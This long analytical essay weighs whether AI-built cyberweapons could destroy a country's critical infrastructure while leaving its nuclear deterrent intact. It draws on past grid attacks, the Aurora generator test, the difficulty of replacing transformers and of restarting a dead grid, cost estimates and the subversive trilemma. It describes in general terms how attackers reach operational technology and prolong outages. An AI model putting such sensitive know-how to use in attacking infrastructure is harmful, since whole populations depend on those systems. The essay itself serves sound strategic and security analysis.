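# AI-Built Cyberweapons Against a State's Critical Infrastructure, and the Nuclear Deterrent They Would Leave in Place

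## The claim and the terms it rests on

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society needs to function, such as power, water, fuel, communications, finance and transport. Computers run nearly all of it, so software can damage it, and states and criminals have used software to attack parts of it for years. Some strategists now expect artificial intelligence to make possible a single attack that would wreck most of a country's infrastructure but leave its nuclear weapons untouched. They think the owner of such a weapon could defeat a nuclear-armed rival. Nobody has publicly shown that such a weapon exists.

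*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the term "subnuclear superweapon" for this idea. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The paper is mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and what rival states would do if one of them were about to get it. It was published in a standard version and a longer "expert version", with the passage on superweapons in section 3.1.2 of the latter.

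### Subnuclear dominance and strategic monopoly

A superweapon is a weapon that would give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals. Hendrycks and his co-authors sort superweapons into two tiers by what happens to the rivals' nuclear forces.

The lower tier is subnuclear dominance, the power to subdue adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence. The first example is an AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly and comprehensively destroy a state's critical infrastructure. The other examples are drones and electromagnetic-pulse devices, which burn out electronics with a burst of energy.

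The upper tier is strategic monopoly, an advantage so great that it upends the nuclear balance and leaves rivals subject to one state's will. A state might gain it by making the ocean "transparent" so that missile submarines cannot hide, locating mobile land-based missile launchers, or building missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival could still fire.

All three examples attack the rival's ability to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence works by threat of retaliation: a government gains nothing by striking first if it would lose its own cities in return. A state has a second-strike capability if its nuclear forces can survive an attack and retaliate. States get this capability by hiding missiles under the sea, moving them on trucks, burying them in hardened silos or building a great many. When two rivals both have it, each can destroy the other no matter who strikes first, a condition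 known as mutual assured destruction.

Defeating a second-strike capability is hard because a few surviving warheads are enough to deter. If a hypothetical state has 300 warheads, an attacker who destroys 95% of them leaves 15. If missile defences then stop four out of five of those, three get through, and each can destroy a city. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, applies the same reasoning to more speculative methods, such as swarms of tiny drones that jam missile launchers with small explosions. He expects the drones to miss some launchers, which could leave the victim with dozens of warheads to fire. Hendrycks accepts most of this. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, his post announcing the paper, he writes that a strategic monopoly probably requires undermining mutual assured destruction, which he calls "a high bar".

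Getting around a nuclear deterrent is not impossible, and the slowness of military construction helps the attacker. The United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives these dates to illustrate how hard it would be to modify a deterrent as fast as an adversary's AI could find ways around it.

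The cyberweapon is attractive because its owner could use it without the difficult task of disabling the target state's nuclear deterrent, including its submarines, which the weapon would leave untouched.

A weapon's tier depends on its target, and weapons in different tiers may use identical underlying technology. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys people who expect the first state with superintelligence to win a "decisive strategic advantage", and its list of the weapons involved includes cyberwarfare that could completely disable a rival's means of retaliation. Such a cyberweapon belongs with strategic monopoly because its target would be nuclear command and control, the warning, communication and decision systems through which nuclear forces are ordered to act. Delaney doubts that it would work, since a state can keep those systems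 thoroughly air-gapped, or physically unconnected to any outside network. The "splendid first cyber strike" in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) could mean either kind of weapon. Electromagnetic pulses are also hard to assign to one tier. A nuclear detonation high in the atmosphere produces a very large one, and a state that set one off would have started a nuclear war, whatever tier its planners had in mind.

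Hendrycks's wording is slightly inconsistent here. In the post he describes superweapons as feasible advances that would call nuclear deterrence between states into question. That description fits a transparent ocean, but it fits a subnuclear weapon only if he means that deterrence would remain in place and no longer protect anyone, which is a much stranger situation and the one worth examining.

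### An assertion in one sentence

Hendrycks and colleagues give the cyberweapon only one sentence, although their argument depends heavily on it. They say what it would do and go on to the next example, without arguing that anyone could build it or that a country struck by it would be slow to recover.

They do argue in sections 3.2.2 and 3.2.3 that infrastructure is fragile, but the attackers there are rogue actors such as terrorists. A terrorist group succeeds if it poisons one city's water, while a rival state that wants subnuclear dominance has to disable nearly all of its target's infrastructure and then face retaliation. Hendrycks makes the same distinction when he writes that powerful nations can deter each other while non-state actors "cannot be subject to robust deterrence". This evidence may therefore help to show that the damage is possible, but it cannot show that a nuclear-armed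 victim would accept it without retaliating.

The paper's larger argument does not depend on superweapons working. Hendrycks says the prospect of superweapons helps to convey why powerful states will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, and fear of a weapon that turns out not to work can still lead a government to sabotage a rival's AI projects. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises the whole strategy without mentioning superweapons. But whether such weapons could exist still matters, because fear of them can do harm. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that expecting an overwhelming first-mover advantage can drive an all-out race that poses serious risks to a country taking part.

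### What a cyberweapon consists of

A cyberweapon is software meant to disrupt or damage an adversary's systems, together with the access it needs. The access matters as much as the code, so a cyberweapon usually can't be stored like a bomb until somebody wants it, though people often picture it that way.

Lin, in *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons*, divides a cyberweapon into penetration and payload. Penetration means getting into the target, through the internet or by physical intrusion, and exploiting a vulnerability there. The payload is the program that then deletes or alters files, spreads copies of itself or sends commands to a machine. The National Academies count three parts because they separate the vulnerability from access to it. This distinction is useful because an attacker may know of a flaw in a power station's controllers but have no way to reach them.

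The most prized vulnerabilities are zero-days, software flaws that attackers can use before the maker has a fix. The name refers to the number of days the victim has had to prepare. Using a zero-day tends to reveal it, so, as Lin points out, a given weapon often works only once. The victim studies the intrusion and fixes the flaw, and the next attack needs a different one.

An attacker can enter a system quietly and wait to run the payload. Hidden access gained in advance and kept for later use is called pre-positioned access. A defender who discovers it usually cannot tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack, because only the payload distinguishes the two.

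The kind of computer the attacker has reached also matters. Office networks handle email, payroll and accounts. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that run physical processes. They open valves, trip circuit breakers and set the speed of turbines. The US standards agency NIST counts transport systems and building controls as OT and says that OT can be found in all critical infrastructures. It has a separate security manual for OT, Stouffer, Pease and colleagues' *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023).

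Two attacks that Lin describes show the difference. In August 2012 attackers caused enormous disruption at Aramco, Saudi Arabia's national oil company, by wiping the data and operating systems of 30,000 computers on its network. Stuxnet, in 2009 and 2010, attacked industrial controllers and destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. An organisation can reinstall an operating system, but it can't restore a broken centrifuge from a backup. The Congressional Research Service (2015) reported that some consider Stuxnet the first cyberweapon, and it remains the natural model for anyone imagining destructive software.

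Stuxnet also suggests that a weapon of its kind is hard to build quickly. Lin notes that its makers had first tested it on facilities at Dimona, the Israeli nuclear complex. A weapon against physical machinery can require experts in that machinery and sometimes a faithful replica of the target to practise on. All that effort went into attacking one type of machine, and a country's infrastructure contains thousands of types.

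### The claim in seven premises

The sentence in *Superintelligence Strategy* contains seven separate claims, some about engineering and some about the thinking of political leaders. The name fits the weapon only if all seven are true.

1. Digital access can cause lasting damage. If the victim can restart its systems within days, the attacker has caused a crisis and very little else. One commenter under Hendrycks's post put the doubt bluntly: cyberattacks cannot disable anything reliably, or "for more than days to weeks". The commenter had data centres in mind and gave no evidence, but the objection applies just as well to a power grid.

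2. The attack can reach most of a country at once. Lin thinks a large and long-lasting effect from a single cyberweapon is very hard to get, because the targets differ from one another and each type needs its own attack. The danger grows wherever many operators use the same equipment, since one program can then affect all of them.

3. AI supplies skill and labour that states lacked. The Atlantic Council's *A Primer on the Proliferation of Offensive Cyber Capabilities* (2021) names five pillars of offensive capability: finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, writing payloads, controlling the software remotely once it is inside, managing the operation, and training and supporting the people who do all this. Only some of that is coding. Much of the public evidence about AI comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks on which researchers test attack and defence skills, and a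 simulated network is easier to attack than a country.

4. The attack stays on its target. Software that spreads by itself can travel to the victim's neighbours, to the attacker's allies or back home. The worry is sharper for what Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, call military AI cyber agents, meaning autonomous AI cyberweapons. Staying on target also means staying out of nuclear command and control.

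5. Defences do not close the gap in time. Defenders will have AI as well. The same commenter expected AI-developed security to adapt to any known kind of attack shortly after it appeared. "Shortly after" is little comfort if the attack comes only once and everywhere, so the premise turns on whether defenders can find and fix their weaknesses before the day.

6. The victim keeps its nuclear forces but does not use them. Every nuclear state has some nuclear threshold, a level of harm at which it would use nuclear weapons, and the attack has to stay below it. The attacker has to guess where it lies.

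7. The attacker gains something worth the risk. Wrecking a country is different from getting anything out of it. The usual route would be coercion: getting an adversary to act, or not to act, by threatening or inflicting harm. A threat is awkward here, because an attacker who reveals enough of the weapon to be believed also shows the defender where to look.

Lin wrote his list of difficulties before AI systems could do much of this work, and some of them were shortages of labour. Attackers needed labour to craft a different attack for each type of target, and for most of the work of learning in detail how a plant fits together. If AI makes that labour cheap, the second and third premises both become a good deal more plausible. Other difficulties seem harder for AI to remove. A replica of a turbine hall still has to be physically built, and even a clever attacker can't exploit a vulnerability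 that the victim has repaired.

An argument with seven premises is also weaker than it seems when you read it, because the probabilities of the premises multiply. Delaney does this calculation for another argument from the same paper, about sabotage of AI projects. He splits it into three premises, gives them roughly 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming the earlier ones are true, and gets about 25% for the whole argument. By the same method, seven premises give 48% if each gets a generous 90%, and 21% if each gets 80%. The 90% and 80% are illustrative, not anyone's estimates.

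The rule about supposing the earlier premises true matters most at the sixth, which says that the victim would not respond with nuclear weapons. If the first five premises are true, the victim has lost most of its power, water and communications for a long time, and its leaders know or suspect who did it. The sixth premise may seem easy to believe because the cyberattacks that come to mind are much smaller. The more effective the weapon is, the less safe it is to assume that the victim would not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Anyone who defends the claim has to find a level of destruction high enough to be decisive but low enough not to provoke nuclear retaliation, and it is not obvious that such a level exists.

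### Three hypothetical cases at the boundary

Suppose criminals plant ransomware, software that locks files until somebody pays, at the company that runs a large fuel pipeline, and filling stations run dry across a region. The attack is serious but nowhere near a superweapon, because only one company is in trouble, the pipe is undamaged, and the government has no reason to concede anything. The company might even have shut the pipeline down itself because its office network could no longer send bills, in which case the attackers never reached OT.

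Now suppose a hostile state cuts off electricity across an entire country for a week. This attack has enough reach, and people would die. But the power returns on the eighth day because the generators and transformers are intact, and the attacker faces an angry nuclear state that still functions. The attack was sudden and close to comprehensive, but it did not destroy much. It could still be a formidable military tool, since a week-long blackout might greatly help an invading army. To become the weapon that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, it would have to ruin the equipment, so that the outage lasted many months, and also take down water, fuel and communications.

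In the last case, the attack does all of that and also blinds the victim's missile warning system, the satellites and radars that would detect an incoming nuclear strike. Every warhead and submarine is untouched, but the weapon is no longer subnuclear, because the warning system is part of nuclear command and control, and leaders who have lost it cannot tell whether the blackout is the whole attack or the start of a nuclear one. The attacker has not won a strategic monopoly either, since the submarines can still fire. It has disturbed deterrence without defeating it, which is probably the worst position to be in. An attacker could end up there by accident if a warning radar depended on the civilian power or data lines that the attack brought down.

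## Disruption, physical destruction and slow recovery

The first premise is that digital access can cause lasting damage, but victims have repaired most damage from cyberattacks quickly. Recovery time depends on which of four effects the attacker achieves.

The mildest outcome is an interruption of service. An attacker opens circuit breakers or stops a pump, and customers lose power or water, but the equipment still works. Engineers can restore service once they regain control, usually within hours.

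Restoring wiped computers takes days or weeks. The victim has to reinstall software on thousands of machines, and it needs backups that the attacker has not erased. Aramco lost 30,000 computers in 2012 and announced less than two weeks later that its main internal network was working again. It kept producing oil throughout. The shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days after NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in 2017.

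Repairing or replacing physically broken equipment could take an afternoon for a control unit with a spare in stock, or several years for a large transformer.

An attacker can also prevent recovery by breaking back in, wiping the backups or disabling whatever engineers need for the restart. Axios' *The Big One*, based on interviews with seven former officials and security experts, reports former US defence secretary Leon Panetta's worry that AI will help adversaries cut power and then disable backup systems. Such attacks could turn an interruption into a long outage without destroying heavy equipment, but the attacker has to keep succeeding while the victim's engineers are hunting for the intruder.

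Whether "destroy" is the right word depends on how long the blackout lasts. A modern country can get through a short one on stored supplies. Hospitals have generator fuel for a few days, many phone masts have batteries for a few hours, and water towers drain slowly. When these run out, each failure starts to cause others. The hospital's generator needs a diesel delivery, the depot needs electricity to pump the diesel, and the driver can't phone the hospital or the depot. So a two-week blackout is probably much more than fourteen times as bad as a one-day blackout.

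No official line separates disruption from destruction. A sensible standard is to call an attack destructive if the outage outlasts stored supplies and the victim can't end it just by undoing what the attacker did. By that standard, an attack would have to keep a country's systems down for at least weeks, and probably months, to match the sentence in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

Electricity is the best place to test this, because nearly everything else runs on it and attackers have put the most effort into attacking it. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that telecommunications, finance, health care and transport all rely heavily on the grid.

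### What attackers have broken so far

| Attack | Target | Effect | Who lost service | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | Uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran | About 1,000 centrifuges broken | Nobody outside the plant | Months |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Three regional electricity distributors | Power cut, computers wiped | About 225,000 customers | Hours for the power, months for the control systems |
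| Ukraine, December 2016 | One transmission substation near Kyiv | Power cut | About a fifth of Kyiv's demand | About an hour |
| Poland, December 2025 | About 30 wind and solar farms, two heat-and-power plants, one manufacturer | Control units ruined, one turbine stopped | No electricity or heat customers | Turbine back after a short outage |

A state can repair even physical destruction fairly quickly if it can make the broken parts itself. Stuxnet, the clearest case of software breaking many machines, destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. But Iran made its own centrifuges, was used to the early model breaking down, and had spares. International inspectors' cameras showed workers removing the broken machines and installing new ones over the following months, and Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing. American officials later claimed that they had delayed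 the nuclear programme by eighteen months to two years, but some outside analysts doubt this.

The attacks on Ukraine's grid affected far more people but did far less physical damage. On 23 December 2015, attackers struck three distribution companies within half an hour. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. The first reports gave 80,000, which was one company's figure. A customer is a metered connection, so the number of people affected was larger. Crews restored power within a few hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, according to eWeek's *Hackers Infiltrated Ukrainian Power Grid Months Before Cyber-Attack*.

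The wiped computers caused trouble for much longer. Two months later the companies were still running "under constrained operations", according to a US government statement quoted in Tripwire's *U.S. ICS-CERT Confirms Cyber Intrusions Behind Ukraine Power Outages*. Customers would not have noticed, since their power was back. In a 2021 update to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the US government attributed the attack to Russian state hackers.

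In 2019 Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the security company Dragos, re-examined the software used in the 2016 attack, which had looked like a smaller repeat of the one in 2015. He concluded that the one-hour blackout was only a preliminary step. The attackers had also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment when the current becomes dangerous. They seem to have expected Ukrainian engineers to rush to restore power by hand, as they had the year before, without realising that the equipment was no longer protected. A surge could then have wrecked it. This part of the attack failed because of a programming mistake.

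If Slowik is right, attackers were already trying in 2016 to turn an outage of hours into one of weeks or months. But he inferred this intention from the code, and it is uncertain how much damage the attack would have done even without the mistake. Disabling the protective relays causes damage only if a dangerous surge follows while they are still down.

The attack on Poland on 29 December 2025 is the most informative recent case because the attackers plainly wanted to destroy things. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, compares it to arson. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) describes attacks on more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, during snowstorms and low temperatures. The attackers ruined the control units that let the grid operator monitor and command each farm remotely, but the farms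 kept generating. The attackers had also spent months inside the heating plant's network, but security software blocked their data-wiping program and the heat stayed on.

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed another victim, a smaller heat-and-power plant serving 50,000 residents. The attackers shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. The operators reacted quickly, the outage was short, and residents kept their heat. Stopping a turbine causes only an interruption, because the operators can restart it.

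Dragos reported that some of the Polish equipment was beyond repair, according to The Record's *Cyberattack on Poland’s power grid hit around 30 facilities, new report says*. This is physical destruction, but "permanently damaged" equipment can be a very modest loss. A control unit is a small box, far cheaper and easier to replace than a turbine, and losing it does not stop the turbine from turning.

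Polish officials said the attack could have cut off electricity to up to half a million people. Donald Tusk, the prime minister, said the system was never at risk, according to Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*. Both statements can be true, since half a million people can lose power without the national grid collapsing. CERT Polska's analysis supports Tusk on the wind and solar farms. It found that the attackers had enough access to risk disrupting generation there, but that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 sites had stopped.

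Two reported attacks in 2026 interrupted service without any known lasting damage. In January, US Cyber Command reportedly turned power off and on in Venezuela to support the mission to capture President Nicolás Maduro, according to CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*. Georgia Tech describes the Caracas blackout as a manipulation of control systems, with no towers bombed or lines cut. In July, suspected Iranian hackers reportedly kept a British power plant offline for four days, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*. Officials have said almost nothing about the British attack. SecurityWeek notes that the story did not come out until late August and infers that the plant was not a major one.

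Other cases of software damaging heavy machinery are rare. A German government report published in 2014 described an attack that left workers at a steel mill unable to shut down a blast furnace properly, causing severe damage to the furnace. Hackers claimed responsibility for a fire at an Iranian steelworks in 2022. Each of these attacks damaged a single site.

States may be able to do more than the public record shows, since they have good reason to save their best cyberweapons for a war. But Russia has been fighting a full-scale war against Ukraine since 2022 and has relied on missiles to wreck Ukraine's transformers. That is fairly strong evidence that breaking heavy grid equipment with software was still difficult, at least for Russia and before AI could do much of the work of developing cyberweapons.

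### The Aurora generator test

The best evidence that software can break heavy grid equipment comes from a March 2007 test at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory. Engineers set out to destroy a 27-ton diesel generator using only commands sent to its controls.

All the generators on a grid have to turn in step. If operators connect one that is out of step, the rest of the grid forces it into step almost instantly, and the shock can break its shaft or coupling. Power stations have equipment to prevent this. In the 2007 Aurora test, engineers subjected a generator to several such shocks, and within about three minutes it was smoking heavily and beyond repair. American television showed a video of the test that September.

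The test showed that a digital command can physically destroy a large rotating machine. Some engineers had doubted this because they expected the protective equipment to intervene.

Aurora did not show that an outsider could do the same to a working power station. The engineers already had access to the controls and knew exactly how the system fitted together, so they tested only the payload, not how an attacker would get in. The generator produced a little over 2 megawatts, while a large power-station unit produces several hundred and has more elaborate protection. Utilities can also install devices that block this kind of damage. The engineers broke only one machine, and losing one would barely affect a working grid.

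### Why transformers are slow to replace

Large transformers would be the obvious target for an attacker who wanted to cause damage that lasted for years. Transformers change the voltage of electricity. Power stations use them to raise the voltage so that power can travel long distances with little loss, and substations near cities use them to lower it again. Without the right transformer, a power station can't deliver its output to a city, even if both are undamaged.

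The largest transformers weigh hundreds of tons. Manufacturers build most of them to order, because each has to suit the voltages and layout of its site, and only a limited number of factories can do the work. Building one takes special electrical steel and a lot of skilled work winding copper by hand. The finished transformer must then travel by ship, special railway wagon or very slow lorry, sometimes over bridges that engineers have to check first. In 2024 the US National Infrastructure Advisory Council put the wait for a large transformer at 80 to 210 weeks, or about one and a half to four years.

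Most of that wait is time spent in manufacturers' queues. In an emergency, a government could move its own orders to the front, take transformers from less important sites and use whatever spares existed, so the first replacements would arrive much sooner. This would probably work well for two or three broken transformers, but it would not for a hundred, because the spares would run out and every factory would already be busy.

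It is much harder to say how software would break large transformers. A transformer is mostly copper and steel in a tank of oil, with no spinning shaft to force out of alignment. It usually fails through overheating or a violent electrical fault. Relays disconnect it when either begins, and many transformers also have mechanical safety devices with no computer in them. An attacker would therefore have to cause one of these conditions and stop every layer of protection from responding. The 2016 attack on Ukraine may have been an attempt at something similar. No one is publicly known to have destroyed a large transformer with software.

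A grid can also keep working after losing many transformers. In April 2013, gunmen knocked out 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California, which supplied part of Silicon Valley. The utility took 27 days to repair the site, but it routed power around the damage and there was no major blackout. To cause a long regional blackout, an attacker would have to break transformers at many substations, including those that would otherwise carry the rerouted power.

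### Restarting a dead grid

A blackout can last for some time even if no equipment is damaged, because most power stations need electricity to start. A gas or coal station has to run pumps, fans and control computers before it can generate anything, and it normally takes the electricity for them from the grid. If the whole grid is down, engineers have to rebuild it from the few stations that can start by themselves, a process called a black start.

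Engineers begin with a hydroelectric dam, or a small gas turbine, that has its own batteries or diesel engine. They send its output down a line to a larger power station, which can then run its pumps and start up. They connect some customers early because the generators need a steady load to run properly. They repeat this with more stations and neighbourhoods to create an electrical island. Teams elsewhere build other islands, and the engineers then synchronise the islands and join them.

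At every stage of the restart, supply has to match demand almost exactly. Suppose a dam has 50 megawatts available and the engineers connect a suburb that normally uses 30. After hours without power, all the fridges, heaters and water pumps switch on together, and the suburb draws 60. The generator slows down, its protection system disconnects it, and the engineers have to begin again. To avoid this, they connect customers in small blocks, which makes the recovery slow.

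Restoring power also gets harder with delay. Substations rely on batteries to run their breakers and communications while the grid is down, and these usually last hours rather than days. Nuclear power stations are little help early on because they need outside power for their safety systems and can take days to restart after a sudden shutdown.

For an attacker who can't break heavy machinery, the best chance of a long outage is to cause a blackout and then interfere with the restart. Wiped control-room computers would slow the engineers down, and an intruder who still had access could open the breakers again. But after the first few hours everyone would know there was an attack. Operators could then disconnect the control network and send people to work the switches by hand, as they did in Ukraine, which is slower but removes much of the attacker's access. Interference could probably stretch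 a one-day blackout to several days. Several months seems much less likely if nothing is broken, although no country has had to restart a national grid against an active opponent.

Recovery also depends on outside help. If a neighbouring grid still works, engineers can borrow power from it and skip the slowest part of a black start. Utilities also borrow crews and spare parts after storms. An attack on most of a country at once would leave fewer neighbours to borrow from, so recovery would probably take longer than it does after an ordinary blackout.

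### Three blackouts without an attacker

Accidents and storms have caused far larger blackouts than any known cyberattack.

On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and failed. A software fault had disabled the alarms in the local control room, so the operators did not react in time, and the failure spread across eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario. About 50 million people lost power. More than 500 generating units shut down, most because their protection systems disconnected them before they were damaged. Most customers had power again within two days, but some parts of the United States were without it for four, and Ontario had further cuts for over a week. The joint US-Canadian inquiry reported estimates that the blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion.

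The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was about as large but ended sooner. Voltage on the grid rose out of control, which caused power stations to disconnect themselves. Within seconds, more than 50 million people across almost the whole peninsula lost power. Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack. Engineers restarted the grid using hydroelectric stations and power imported from France and Morocco, and nearly everyone had electricity by the next morning.

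These two cases show that a huge blackout can happen without physical destruction. Both were sudden and affected tens of millions of people, but both countries' grids were largely back within days because the equipment had survived. A grid goes dark partly because protection systems disconnect equipment to prevent damage. An attack that only triggered a collapse would set off the same protection, so the victim's equipment would still work.

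Restoring power can take months when the equipment is destroyed, as it was in Puerto Rico. In September 2017, Hurricane Maria cut power to all of the island's roughly 1.5 million electricity customers. Nearly half still had no power after 100 days, and the last waited about eleven months. A study for the island's government estimated 2,975 excess deaths over roughly half a year, though the lack of electricity was only one of the causes.

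Puerto Rico's outage comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "destroy". But the wind did most of the damage by knocking down lines, poles and pylons, which software cannot do. The island's utility was also bankrupt and had neglected its network for years, and repair crews had to bring in nearly everything by sea or air. To cause an outage as long, a cyberattacker would have to ruin equipment that software can reach, mainly generators and transformers, and ruin so much of it that the victim could not manage on the rest.

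### Two estimates of the cost

In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge published *Business Blackout*, the best-known estimate of what a cyberattack on the US grid might cost. Lloyd's wanted to test whether insurers could cope with an unlikely but technologically possible event, not to forecast one. The scenario did not involve AI.

The study's scenario is an Aurora-style attack in which malicious software damages generators in the north-eastern United States, cutting power to 93 million people across fifteen states and Washington DC. *Business Blackout*, an Insurance Journal article about the study, gives losses of up to $1 trillion in the most extreme version of the scenario and insurance claims of more than $70 billion. Losses in the mildest version are $243 billion.

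The Lloyd's study's loss estimates depend mostly on two assumptions. The first is that modest damage is enough to cause a widespread blackout. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that only 10% of the targeted generators had to go down. The second is that repairs are slow. Some areas get their power back within a day, but others wait for weeks. Lloyd's also added up lost output over five years, so its totals include long after-effects.

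A study in the journal *Risk Analysis* estimated a tiny fraction of this loss, assuming an attack about the size of the one on Ukraine in 2015. UK Construction Media reported that the study put the loss from such an attack on London at between £20.6 million, with four substations down, and £111.4 million, with fourteen. The two studies' estimates differ because they assume attacks of very different scale.

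The more recent estimate comes from *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, which Matthew van der Merwe wrote in July 2026 for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. He estimates that an AI-enabled attack would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in economic damage.

That is about $143 per person per day. The average American produces about $240 a day, so the estimate implies that a blacked-out region loses somewhat more than half of its output. This seems reasonable for one week, but it would be a poor guide to the second month, when the losses would include closed businesses and deaths.

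GovAI says that this would be about ten thousand times as disruptive as any grid cyberattack on record. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A hundred million people without power for 168 hours makes 16.8 billion person-hours. If all 225,000 Ukrainian customers affected in 2015 had lost power for six hours, and each counted as one person, the total would be 1.35 million person-hours, about twelve thousand times less. As of March 2026, the United States had avoided any large-scale breach of its grid, according to McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*.

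GovAI's summary of the findings describes the likelihood in words and gives no probability. It considers two ways to cause the blackout: physically damaging critical equipment, or triggering a cascading blackout and then sustaining it. Neither depends on a single technical breakthrough. The main obstacle is coordinating many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. The most capable states may already be able to do this, but outside an active conflict, the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to hold them back.

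AI might therefore change less than expected. GovAI considers the effect on risk unclear if AI makes the attack easier for states that could already carry it out, because a lack of ability was not what held them back. AI good enough to let low-skilled attackers do the same would probably also have created more serious dangers in other fields. GovAI concludes that AI companies should not use the $100 billion scenario to decide when to impose costly safeguards designed for it. Attacks causing $10 billion of damage look qualitatively easier and may be a more useful warning sign. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, similarly told Axios that AI is "scaling existing weaknesses" rather than creating an entirely new risk.

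The $100 billion attack would be by far the worst cyberattack in history, but it would still fall well short of the weapon in *Superintelligence Strategy*. More than two-thirds of Americans would keep their power, the rest would get it back after about a week, and the attack would cost about 0.3% of the country's annual output. To black out the whole country for months, an attacker would have to break heavy equipment in far more places than anyone has before. Most of those places would have to fail at nearly the same time, before the operators of the others could disconnect.

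## Reaching a whole country's systems at the same moment

The second premise is that one attack can reach most of a country's infrastructure at once. The week-long regional blackout that GovAI studied would require attacking dozens to hundreds of targets, and a whole country has far more. The United States has about 3,000 electricity companies and about 50,000 community water systems. Attackers could ignore most of the water systems because they are tiny, but they would still have to reach the few thousand that supply most of the population.

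### What the attackers have to get right

To stop the pumps at one water company, attackers need access to the company's office network, and from there to the OT that runs the pumps. They also have to learn how the plant works, including what the staff can do by hand and what the safety equipment will block. They need a payload that damages this plant's machines, and the same payload may be useless at the next company. Their access has to survive updates, new equipment and security searches until the day of the attack, when the payload has to go off at the same time as those everywhere else.

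Attackers have been slow to learn how a target plant works. Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* reconstructs the preparations for the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid. The hackers sent their first deceptive emails in May 2014. They needed about five months to reach the control systems and another fourteen to learn how to operate them. The resulting blackout lasted six hours and affected less than 1% of Ukraine's population.

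The targets should all fail within a few hours of each other, because other operators will start disconnecting their control networks once they hear the news. Attackers who send an order over the internet can choose their moment, but they lose any target whose connection is down. A payload set to go off at a preset time needs no message, but a government that changes its mind may be unable to call the attack off. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, the hackers worked the controls themselves, which is flexible but takes skilled people for every target. The attack on more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms in December 2025 is probably the widest same-day attack on separate power sites so far, and no customer lost power.

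### The subversive trilemma

Maschmeyer, a researcher at ETH Zurich, argues that these demands conflict. He treats hacking as a kind of subversion, like placing a spy in a factory. The attackers secretly exploit a weakness in a system somebody else designed, then use that system against its owner. An owner who notices them can throw them out, so success depends almost entirely on staying hidden.

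He judges an operation by three qualities:

- Speed is how quickly the attackers get from starting work to causing an effect.
- Intensity combines the severity of the effect at each target with the number of targets.
- Control is how well the attackers command the systems they have entered and the effects they cause.

His "subversive trilemma" is that improving one of these usually makes the other two worse, and that attackers can maximise at most two. Attackers in a hurry study the target less, so they make more mistakes and defenders catch them more often. With more targets, there are also more people who might notice something. Tight control takes long study, and it may mean leaving out targets whose reactions the attackers can't predict. Stuxnet's makers gave up speed and spent about five years developing it.

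Maschmeyer tests the idea on five operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017, all of which he attributes to Russian-sponsored hackers. The attack on the election commission took two or three months to prepare, but the hackers overlooked the commission's backups, and officials restored the system before the vote. The two attacks on the power grid took 19 and 31 months to prepare. NotPetya took six. It disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine and cost the country about 0.5% of its annual output, but its makers lost control of it and it spread to 65 countries. The same group spent twelve months preparing BadRabbit, a more controlled program that it started before NotPetya and released four months after it. BadRabbit reached about 200 targets, and Maschmeyer found no strategic effect.

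Some of these operations also depended on luck. Every company hit in the 2015 grid attack had discovered the intrusion months earlier, but none acted on it. Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons* says that past operations often look messier and less successful than media coverage suggests.

Five cases are not much evidence for a general rule, particularly when one country sponsored all of them and one group carried out four. The preparation times are weaker evidence than they appear, because both grid figures seem to start from the emails of May 2014. If so, the 2016 attack took about twelve months of further work after the 2015 attack, less than the 2015 attack itself had taken. Maschmeyer also found no case that tested his prediction about attackers who increase speed alone.

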